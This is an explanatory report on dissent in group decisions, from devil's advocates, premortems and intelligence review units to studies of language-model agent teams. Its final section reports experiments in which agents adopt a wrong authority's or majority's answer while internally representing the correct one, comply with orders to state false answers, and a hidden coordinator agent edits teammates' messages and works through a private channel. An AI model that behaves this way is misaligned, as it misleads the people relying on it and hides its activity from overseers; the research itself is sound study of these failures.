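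Assigning a devil's advocate mainly helps with voicing objections, because it gives someone both permission and a duty to object. The advocate still has to notice the flaw, and one who shares the group's assumptions may attack the cost of the new coffee plant without questioning the growth forecast. Leaders may even become less likely to heed an objection they dislike, because they can tell themselves that the advocate is only doing her job.

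No measure in the table shows how often groups decided correctly. The closest evidence comes from the pilot-selection experiment, where groups whose members really disagreed chose the best candidate more often.

A chairman should therefore find out whether anyone disagrees before he appoints a devil's advocate. He can ask for written preferences before the discussion, as the researchers did. If one adviser opposes the plan, it makes sense to let her argue in her own name. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that calling her the devil's advocate would lose the benefit of her sincerity, and he can give that role to someone else.

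If everyone in a group agrees, it may be possible to find a sincere opponent outside the group. The Catholic Church created the original devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, according to Spirituality & Health, it heard the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. Hitchens clearly believed his argument, though the Church judged it irrelevant.

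In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview by Schlitz, Nemeth also recommends a practice of the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm's staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. Her view is plausible because several days of work might create real doubts, but she offers no comparison to support it, and the staff are still arguing against the decision because they were asked to.

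### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people also criticise on request, but everyone does it and nobody has to oppose a colleague. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in the *Harvard Business Review* with *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Collins sets out the steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that would normally seem impolite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

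At the coffee company, the managing director might say, "It's two years from now and the new plant is standing half empty. Write down what happened." An employee who would hesitate to call his sales forecast optimistic can now write "we lost the supermarket contract" without contradicting him, because he has already said the plan failed. Because everyone writes before anyone speaks, people can't simply repeat the first answer they hear.

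Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers then disclosed that they already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein chose the example to illustrate his method, so it can't show how often a premortem finds something important.

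He also cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he says showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins checked the original and found that people who imagined this produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers had not assessed whether those reasons were any good.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, ran a more direct test by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and rate their confidence in it several times. Each participant critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, carried out a premortem, or was in a comparison group. The premortem lowered confidence more than any other method, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of listing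 pros and cons or cons alone. When participants then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. If the coffee managers give their plan a 90% chance of success and a premortem lowers their estimate to 70%, the new estimate is more accurate if the true figure is 60%, but less accurate if it is 90%. The experiment doesn't show which case applies, because nobody carried out the flu plan. The later recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret, since the solutions may have improved the plan or only reassured the people who thought of them.

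The drop in confidence seems to come specifically from imagining failure. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed in confidence from the group that did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

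A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes, provides better evidence on what a premortem finds. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that would set it off near its target. Experts who did not know which method each team had used more often rated the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible, and rated their changes to the plan as more effective.

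The torpedo scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the experts could also check which teams had predicted those risks. The premortem teams did so more often. This comes closer to measuring whether a decision is correct than a confidence rating does, but the premortem was compared only with brainstorming, in which people traditionally hold back their criticism. Comparing it with an appointed critic, or with an engineer who sincerely thought the new fuse was a mistake, would have been a harder test.

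## What have official dissent and red teams achieved in intelligence and the military?

Some intelligence services employ permanent staff to argue against their own analysts, and US law requires alternative analysis. These official dissenters have sometimes been ignored when they were right and influential when they were wrong. Almost nobody has compared decisions made with and without them. Researchers have tested some related methods and found clear gains from training, teamwork and combining separate forecasts, but little benefit from the best-known technique for weighing rival hypotheses.

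### An office for disagreement

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had insisted that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. A lieutenant on Southern Command's intelligence staff had warned of war, but his superiors ignored him.

After the war Aman set up a review unit, often called the devil's advocate unit, to challenge its assessments. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it worked. Kuperwasser had led the research division, whose work the unit criticised, until 2006. The unit wrote papers arguing against the analysts' conclusions, and others on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. It sent them straight to the head of Aman and all major decision makers, so the analysts' managers could not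 hold them back.

Aman also let any analyst write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion. Analysts rarely did so, and Kuperwasser suggested that the official assessments might already include their views.

The table compares these two channels with three American ones. The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is the only American one with a firm requirement that dissenters get a reply.

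| Channel | Who dissents | Who receives it | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aman's review unit | Permanent staff | The head of Aman and major decision makers | No formal duty known |
| Aman's "different opinion" memo | Any analyst | Readers across Aman, including senior officers | Senior officers are expected to respond |
| Team B (1976) | Outside experts with access to secret files | The CIA's director and a presidential advisory board | No, though the CIA's analysts debated them |
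| CIA Red Cell (from 2001) | A small group of CIA analysts | The CIA's director and other senior officials | No |
| Dissent Channel | Any State Department employee | The secretary of state's policy planning staff | Yes, normally within 60 working days |

Official dissent can receive a reply without changing policy. In 2016, 51 American diplomats used the Dissent Channel to call for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama kept his policy.

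### How the unit lost its influence

*The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a history of the Israeli unit by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, acknowledges that heads of intelligence research were among those who doubted the unit's value. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of the book for the Israeli research institute INSS, describes one reason. The unit was supposed to unsettle analysts, but this strained its relations with them, and it could lose its place in the discussions where they formed their estimates. Reviewers who missed those discussions might overlook details and seem poorly informed.

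The historians also concluded that the unit worked best when the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit. This is their judgment from documents and personal accounts, not a measured correlation, but it shows that the unit's standing depended on the person whose organisation it criticised.

By 2023 the unit was very small. Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that Aman had cut the number of officers in the unit and lowered its commander's rank. Hanauer and Connell (2024) report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the unit's staff consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

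### Four warnings before 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters from Gaza attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had already obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack and named it "Jericho Wall". But Aman's senior officers thought that Hamas wanted quiet and lacked the means to carry the plan out.

The head of the review unit disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to decision makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and in front of the head of Aman the next day.

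This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in appearing to have been right. But he said he had distributed the notes widely, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. In a later chapter, *The Perfect Storm*, Kuperwasser writes that nobody knows whether the unit dissented over Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced no one.

The warning was also less specific than it sounds in hindsight. The unit's head argued from political trends, such as Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia. The passages quoted from his letter do not mention Jericho Wall or a mass invasion. According to the headline of a Channel 12 report that Hanauer and Connell cite, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A general who believed him might have put more soldiers on alert, but would not necessarily have prepared for thousands of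 attackers.

Junior staff had noticed more specific signs. Soldiers who watched the border cameras reported people studying the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell report that a senior commander threatened one of these soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote that Hamas was rehearsing the Jericho Wall plan. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

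The sergeant's warnings went to only a few people, and nobody at Aman issued a "different opinion" memo before the attack. Kuperwasser thinks such a memo would have reached senior officers and obliged them to respond. He may be right, but the review unit's notes apparently did reach senior officers, who did not change their minds.

Some senior officers did ask questions. Ynetnews reports that in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the Jericho Wall plan, but no one acted on the order. Two weeks before the attack, Finkelman, by then head of Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, Aman gave the task to the head of the research division's own Palestinian section instead of the review unit, and the section head saw no reason to change the estimate.

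Having several agencies did not help either. After the 1973 failure, Israel came to divide responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza among at least five intelligence bodies. All five used similar information and methods, and all five missed the attack. A leader who treated their agreement as five independent opinions would have made the same mistake as the lead agent whose workers had all copied its date for the factory closure.

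### What the inquiries found

The army published its first findings in February 2025. An army official, quoted by JNS, said there had been "no systematic or significant effort to challenge" Israel's strategic framework over the years. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the findings. The unit's warnings are consistent with this, because they came only in the last weeks.

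A committee of experts under General Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations. According to Israel National News, the committee found that the army had enough good intelligence to raise an alarm, and that investigators had not properly examined what happened to the Jericho Wall plan. The published findings blame seven parts of the army, including Aman, but do not mention the review unit.

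The army's chief of staff later appointed General Roni Numa to investigate the handling of the plan, and the inquiry was still under way in July 2026. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Numa said the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans "placed at our doorstep". His inquiry may establish who read the unit's papers and why they rejected them, which the public findings do not explain.

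Kuperwasser offers the best explanation for now. He thinks people stopped listening to the unit mainly because they knew that the contrary view it presented was not necessarily its own. To see why this matters, suppose a general puts the chance of war this year at 5%, and a unit warns of war in 90% of the years when one is coming and 30% of the years when none is. A warning is then three times as likely when war is coming as when it is not, so it should raise his estimate to about 14%. But if the unit writes a warning every year because that is its job, he learns nothing from the warning and should keep his estimate at 5%.

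He could still learn from the reasons in the paper, but only if he reads them. In laboratory experiments, people who knew that a dissenter was playing a role also benefited less from her arguments, even when she used the same words as a sincere dissenter.

Official approval did not stop the unit's views from being discounted. Aharon Haliva, who led Aman at the time of the attack, had supported publishing the book on the unit, which has an introduction by the head of Aman. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure of their view.

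### Outsiders who were wrong

The CIA's Team B shows the opposite danger. In 1976 a presidential advisory board thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts prepare rival estimates from the same secret files. The most influential of the three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims.

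The organisers chose people for this panel because they already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. Its members therefore dissented sincerely, but all in the same direction. They concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

Anne Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. Reasoning like this is very hard to refute, because an absence of evidence counts in its favour.

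The CIA's own estimates of how fast Soviet forces would modernise turned out to be too high, so the outsiders on Team B who pushed them up made them less accurate. Team B's defenders could point out that the CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. The panel was also right that analysts can wrongly assume an opponent thinks as they do.

A chairman who wants a sincere opponent therefore has to consider how he picks one. If he chooses people because he expects them to say that his analysts underestimate the threat, their saying so is weak evidence that the analysts are wrong.

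### A legal duty to consider alternatives

Immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, created the Red Cell, a small group of analysts told to think unconventionally. Its papers are short and often start from an unusual question. In one, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, the analysts considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. According to a note on these papers, they were meant to provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint. That purpose frees the analysts to speculate, but it also gives readers an easy reason to set the papers aside, as with the Israeli unit.

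After American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Section 1017 requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that, "as appropriate", agencies carry out alternative analysis, which the law also calls red-team analysis. The law does not require policymakers to read the results or respond to them.

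Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all US intelligence analysis, requires analysts themselves to consider plausible alternatives to their main conclusion and to use standard terms for how likely something is and how confident they are. Hanauer and Connell argue that Israel lacked such standards. Some warnings about Hamas only reported what people had seen, while others confidently predicted an invasion, so senior officers could easily dismiss individual reports as alarmist.

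When every analyst must consider alternatives, the organisation does not depend on a separate unit that managers can shrink or ignore. But analysts who are convinced of their conclusion may write a weak alternative just to meet the standard. Sternberg and his co-authors believe that people cannot reliably find their own blind spots and that an organisation needs a separate reviewer to find them. The two approaches can work together, and the American system uses both.

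### What a military red team can show

Armed forces use red teams in two main ways. A staff red team reads a commander's plan, questions its assumptions and tries to describe how the enemy would respond. In an exercise, a red team plays the enemy and tries to win.

The most famous example of the second kind is Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the side representing a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then attacked with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 American ships. The organisers restored the fleet, continued the exercise and later restricted what Van Riper could do. He stepped down as commander in protest.

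The organisers had a reasonable case for restoring the ships, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages. Some officers also thought the simulation had made the fleet unrealistically easy to hit. The restrictions on the enemy's choices are harder to defend, because with them in place the American side's success was no longer evidence that its plan would survive a determined opponent.

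A red team that wins once can show that a plan has a weakness, but not how likely a real enemy is to find it. A red team that fails may only have lacked imagination. Repeated attempts are more informative because they give a success rate. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a rate measures the quality of the defence, but an agency has to act on the result and test again to learn whether the red team led to any improvement.

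Israel could have tested its view of Hamas this way. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have played out the Jericho Wall plan in a war game to see whether Hamas was able to carry it out. Kuperwasser reports that Aman never used a red team to consider the situation from Hamas's point of view. It is uncertain whether a game would have changed anyone's mind, since the officers who thought the plan imaginary might also have dismissed the game as unrealistic.

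### One decision, several probabilities

In spring 2011 the CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. No one had a photograph of him there, so President Obama had to decide from circumstantial evidence whether to send in special forces. Shortly before the raid, officials asked a red team from the National Counterterrorism Center to take a fresh look at the case.

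*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) discusses the estimates Obama received of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. One of the leading CIA analysts put it at 95%, and others put it at about 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. The red team's lowest estimate was 40%. Morell told the president that the estimates differed because of people's experience, not their information. He had lived through the mistake over Iraq's weapons and trusted circumstantial evidence less, while the analysts hunting al-Qaeda had enjoyed several years of success.

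Obama found the range frustrating and said the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this was too low, because most of the estimates were well above 50%. The average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is about 69%. They also argue that when a leader has to decide at once, the combined probability matters more than the spread of the estimates. The spread matters more if there is time to find out why people disagree.

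Bin Laden was there, but one success cannot show whose method was best, because even a 60% chance would have made his presence more likely than not. The case does show a leader receiving dissent in a form he could use. The red team gave him a number as well as a list of doubts, so he could see that even its lowest estimate left a substantial chance of success.

### Testing a structured technique

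No published trial seems to have randomly assigned red teams to real intelligence estimates or military plans and compared the results. The case for official dissent and red teams therefore rests mostly on individual stories. Many come from inquiries into disasters, which are unlikely to record a red team that wasted time or talked a leader out of a sound plan.

Researchers have done more to test structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for organising an analyst's reasoning. Most lists of these techniques include devil's advocacy, red teaming and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. In ACH, the analyst lists all plausible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst should favour the explanation with the least evidence against it,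 rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

Suppose the possible explanations for Hamas's training are that it is showing off and that it plans to invade. A drill in storming a border post fits both, so it should not make an analyst more confident of either. Checking evidence against each explanation is useful discipline, but the analyst still decides what fits. Someone sure that Hamas is showing off can mark every new drill as consistent with that. Kuperwasser reports that Aman occasionally used a method of competing possibilities and still ruled out a large attack above ground.

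In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use the method (ACH) or to work as they liked. The researchers could calculate the task's answers from the evidence. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief), and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

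*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) measured accuracy. It appears to use the same 50 analysts, so the two papers should not count as independent tests. The analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. Those who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the comparison group's.

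The researchers improved accuracy much more by correcting and combining the answers afterwards. Some analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. For example, an analyst might give the four tribes 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%, a total of 150%. Subtracting 12.5 points from each gives 37.5%, 27.5%, 17.5% and 17.5%, which total 100%. Corrections like this, followed by averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

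A puzzle about tribes leaves out much of an analyst's work, such as coming up with explanations, and ACH might help more with that. The RAND Corporation's 2016 review of structured techniques offers some support. According to Hanauer and Connell, it found that reports using the techniques "addressed a broader range of potential outcomes and implications" than other reports. But a report can cover more outcomes without being more accurate, and analysts may have chosen these techniques for questions that already had many possible answers. RAND also found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked.

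*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) makes the more basic criticism that most of the techniques push against a bias in one direction, such as overconfidence, without measuring when they have gone too far. As with the premortem, lowering an analyst's confidence helps only if she was overconfident. Similarly, a review unit created after a surprise attack will look for missed threats, and if it raises too many warnings, the army will mobilise for wars that don't happen.

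Chang and colleagues also objected that splitting a problem into many small judgments can add random error, so that two analysts who broadly agree may fill in a large table differently and reach different conclusions. They did not show that this happens often, but they pointed out that agencies had adopted the techniques without checking.

### Forecasts with scores

From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university groups forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the methods of the group that won in both of the first two years. The group randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams, then scored their forecasts on about 200 questions.

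The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The sum covers every possible answer, and the outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Someone who gave it 10% would score 1.62. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

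Three things improved accuracy. The first was a course in probability, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. In a later study of the tournament, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that such training, which took less than an hour, improved scores by 6% to 11%. The second was teamwork, as people in teams did better than people who worked alone. Team members could share information, and the researchers encouraged them to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. The third was putting the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, which did better still. Because these forecasters were chosen for their skill, the elite teams' results reflect both talent and teamwork.

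The group also combined the forecasts statistically. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why a plain average can be too cautious. If several people each lean towards "yes" for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. One correction turns an average probability p into

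pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a set at 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%. The right value of a depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. Obama's advisers had all seen much the same evidence about the compound, so there was little reason to push their average of 69% much higher.

These results are far stronger than anything available for red teams, because the researchers assigned people at random and scored them against real events. They apply most directly to questions with a clear answer and a deadline. An intelligence service also has to think of the right question, and before October 2023 few people in Israel were asking how many fighters Hamas could send across the border in a morning. A red team might help with that, but the tournament didn't test this, because none of the randomly assigned groups had an appointed dissenter.

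## Do worker agents go along with a lead agent that is wrong?

Language-model agents go along with a wrong authority anywhere from almost never to every time, depending on the model and its prompt. The experiments that show this used labelled experts, groups of peers and managers. The most direct test would give workers good evidence that their own lead agent was wrong and count how many said so, but none of these experiments did that.

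### An experienced clinician who is wrong

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain of five agents to choose a treatment for a patient. The first adds risk scores to the patient's record. The second applies clinical guidelines and correctly recommends Plan A. The third plays a senior clinician, prompted to favour common diagnoses and discount "paper data", and wrongly recommends Plan B. The fourth checks for allergies, dosing errors and similar dangers, and the fifth writes the final plan.

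The researchers ran two versions of this chain ten times each. The final plan was A in all ten runs of one version and B in all ten runs of the other, although the clinician gave the same bad advice in both. The versions differed only in the prompts of the last two agents. In the version that failed, these prompts described the clinician as "highly experienced". They also included a general warning that authorities may be wrong, but it did not help.

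Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten runs are too few to show that. If agents deferred only 70% of the time, about 3% of such experiments would still show deference in all ten runs. The fourth agent also had little room to object, because its instructions limited it to procedural checks and told it not to add its own clinical reasoning. And the clinician did not assign work to anyone, so the experiment tests the effect of a reputation but not of being in charge.

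Deferring to an expert is often sensible, too. If an experienced clinician is right in 90% of cases and a model working alone is right in 80%, an agent that always defers to the clinician will be right more often than one that always trusts itself. It will fail only in the 10% of cases where the clinician is wrong, and this experiment includes only such cases. A fuller test would also count how often agents reject an authority that is right.

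Other research has found a much smaller effect of status. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent tried to persuade another of different status, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, persuaders succeeded 30.9% of the time with higher status and 25.0% with lower status. This was one of the strongest effects in the study, and larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5 showed weaker ones.

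*Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises earlier tests for inserting artificial lines such as "I am an expert" and for measuring only one response. Its own agents talk for 12 turns. Both criticisms apply to the clinician experiment, in which one description made the difference and each agent spoke once. A lead agent also seldom needs such a label, because it has the more practical authority of writing the workers' instructions.

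### Three peers or one

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiments to four open-weight models, whose parameters are public. An agent had to complete a factual statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". To reach the answer, Madrid, it had to work out that the country was Spain, which nobody mentioned. The agent first answered alone. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the agent to complete the statement again.

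The researchers used only facts the model knew, and ran the second round only when the agent's first answer was correct. In some versions, they hid that answer from the agent or had it answer for the first time after hearing its peers. The table gives the share of agents that adopted a wrong answer given by three peers.

| Model | Could see its earlier answer | Earlier answer hidden | Had not answered before |
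|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

When agents could see their earlier answer, a single peer changed it in at most 10% of cases. More peers did not always have more influence. Gemma went along with three peers 25% of the time but with five only 8% of the time.

The reassuring result for a single peer may not apply to a team with one lead agent, because the agents tested had already committed to the right answer and could see it. A worker agent usually reads the lead agent's claim before it has worked anything out. That is closer to the condition in the last column, where every model gave in to three peers at least 43% of the time. It is unknown how often one lead agent would mislead a worker that has not yet formed a view.

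How often agents gave in also depended on the kind of error. Sometimes the peers stated a wrong intermediate step and reasoned correctly from it, as in "The country is Italy, and the capital of Italy is Rome." Agents gave in to this about as often as to a bare wrong answer, or more often, and Gemma did so twice as often (52% compared with 25%). When the peers had the right country but the wrong capital, three of the models gave in no more than 8% of the time, and Gemma 24%. The lead agent in the car-plant example made the first, more persuasive kind of error when it gave its workers a false date and then asked sensible questions based on it.

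A majority can also sway an agent that makes the final decision. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, seven agents relied on popular outlets that carried a false news story, while three relied on specialist sources that corrected it. The agent that weighed their reports concluded that the story was true in six of ten runs. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the specialist sources in the majority, so the story's popularity may have mattered as much as the size of the majority.

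### Does an agent that gives in still disagree?

An agent that gives in to the majority may have been persuaded, or it may still disagree. The withholding rate is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer, so the percentages in the table are withholding rates only if the agents still disagreed when they gave in. Asch could ask his participants afterwards whether they had changed their minds, but a model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, so Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity.

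A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates these numbers into words the model is poised to produce. The researchers applied it when the agent began its second answer and checked whether the correct intermediate step, such as Spain, was among the lens's top 100 entries out of at least 128,000. They subtracted how often a control, such as a country that appeared nowhere in the conversation, made the top 100, because the lens might pick up any country when the question is about countries.

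Among agents that gave in, the correct step appeared more often than the control by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 3 in Llama. But the agents could still see their earlier answer, so a model might have been working backwards from "Madrid" to Spain. When the researchers repeated the test with that answer hidden, the correct step still appeared more often than the control in all four models, by 25 to 43 points. The models were therefore working out the correct step from the question, even as they gave the majority's answer.

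This does not show that the agents believed the original answer. A question about the Sagrada Familia may make a person think of Spain whatever answer they finally give. The agents that gave in also showed traces of the intermediate step behind their peers' answer, although in Llama these were very faint. Both steps could be present because the agent privately disagreed, or because the model activated several related facts and settled on one of them.

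A further control shows that a missing signal is just as hard to interpret. A coordinator told the agents to give a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed, and they complied about 100% of the time. The signal for the correct step had been 48 to 79 points when the agents answered alone. Under this instruction it fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to 4 or fewer in the other three models, even though the researchers knew that the wrong answer was not the agents' own.

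Ni and Zou suggest that an agent told what to say need not work out its own answer. If so, a firm instruction from a lead agent could prevent a worker from noticing an error at all, and the worker would have no objection to withhold. But this coordinator explicitly told agents to ignore their own beliefs, which a lead agent rarely does.

The researchers also tried to restore the original answers by strengthening the signal for the correct step. At the best setting, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the control. It did not work in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen models could therefore still use the step they had apparently abandoned, which is the study's best evidence that they had complied without being persuaded.

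These small models had learned only 3% to 9% of the facts in the researchers' source collection. In three of the four models, agents never gave in on questions about capital cities. They did give in on questions about people's birthplaces and universities, where they may have been less sure of the answer.

### A coordinator the workers cannot see

Workers may not know that a lead agent exists. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran 365 simulations, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and the rest had a hidden coordinator that edited the team's messages. The workers received its edits as policy updates from the system.

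In the first part of the experiment, an automated system made increasingly coercive demands on a group living together. Fukui reports that teams with a hidden coordinator scored nearly one standard deviation higher on a "dissociation" index than teams with a visible leader. Teams with a visible leader did not score significantly higher than teams with no leader. The index only combines how much the agents wrote in a private channel with counts of protective and sexual words, so a high score does not imply a disturbed mind. The largest difference was within the teams with a hidden coordinator, where the coordinator used the private channel for 44% of its actions while its workers used it for 11% of theirs. The coordinator's prompt told it to work behind the scenes without the others' knowledge, so it may have been following instructions.

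In the second part, which is more relevant to dissent, teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, including a security hole and two requirements that contradicted each other. Across all 125 reviews, they found each error at least 98% of the time, and every team found at least one, whether its leader was visible, hidden or absent. However, Fukui counted an error as found when certain keywords appeared, and keywords also appeared in every run on specifications with no planted errors, though about half as many.

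Even if the teams did find nearly all the errors, they never had to contradict a leader. The errors were in a document they had been asked to criticise, so pointing one out was part of the job, much as a nurse can mention missing equipment at a briefing without challenging the surgeon. An error in the leader's own instructions would have been a much harder test. The result also may not apply to other models. In three small pilots with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of runs that found any error fell from 89% to 62% and then to 11%.

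### When a manager can send work back

A lead agent often has the power to reject a worker's output and demand a revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this power while keeping nearly everything else the same. The teams used product listings and customer reviews to write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, drawn from five models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

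Two teams with the same models in the same roles each reported on every laptop, for a total of 86 runs. In the hierarchical team, the manager could return work up to twice with orders about what to fix. In the flat team, the manager could only comment. Five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

Flat teams scored higher on utility, which covers the depth and usability of the analysis (4.72 compared with 4.62, d = 0.42), and slightly higher on clarity. Hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Accuracy did not differ, because 85 of the 86 reports gave every specification in the listing correctly.

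The hierarchical teams' first drafts hedged about as much as the flat teams' finished reports. After the manager demanded a revision, the second draft contained about two more hedging words per thousand but typically kept 88% of the first draft's text. The writer mostly left the analysis in place and made it sound less certain, rather than defending or rethinking it.

Hedging is sometimes appropriate, since a manager may be right that a claim is too confident. The judges that marked the hedged reports down were language models. Two people who compared reports on 20 of the laptops preferred the flat team's in 21 of 39 choices, which is no better than chance. The experiment also didn't separate justified criticism from unjustified criticism, so it can't show how often workers gave in to a manager who was wrong.

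Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager with this power is useful when it can verify the work and harmful when it can only offer an opinion. Their results fit the claim about harm, but they did not test the claim about verification, because the reports contained almost no factual errors for a manager to correct.

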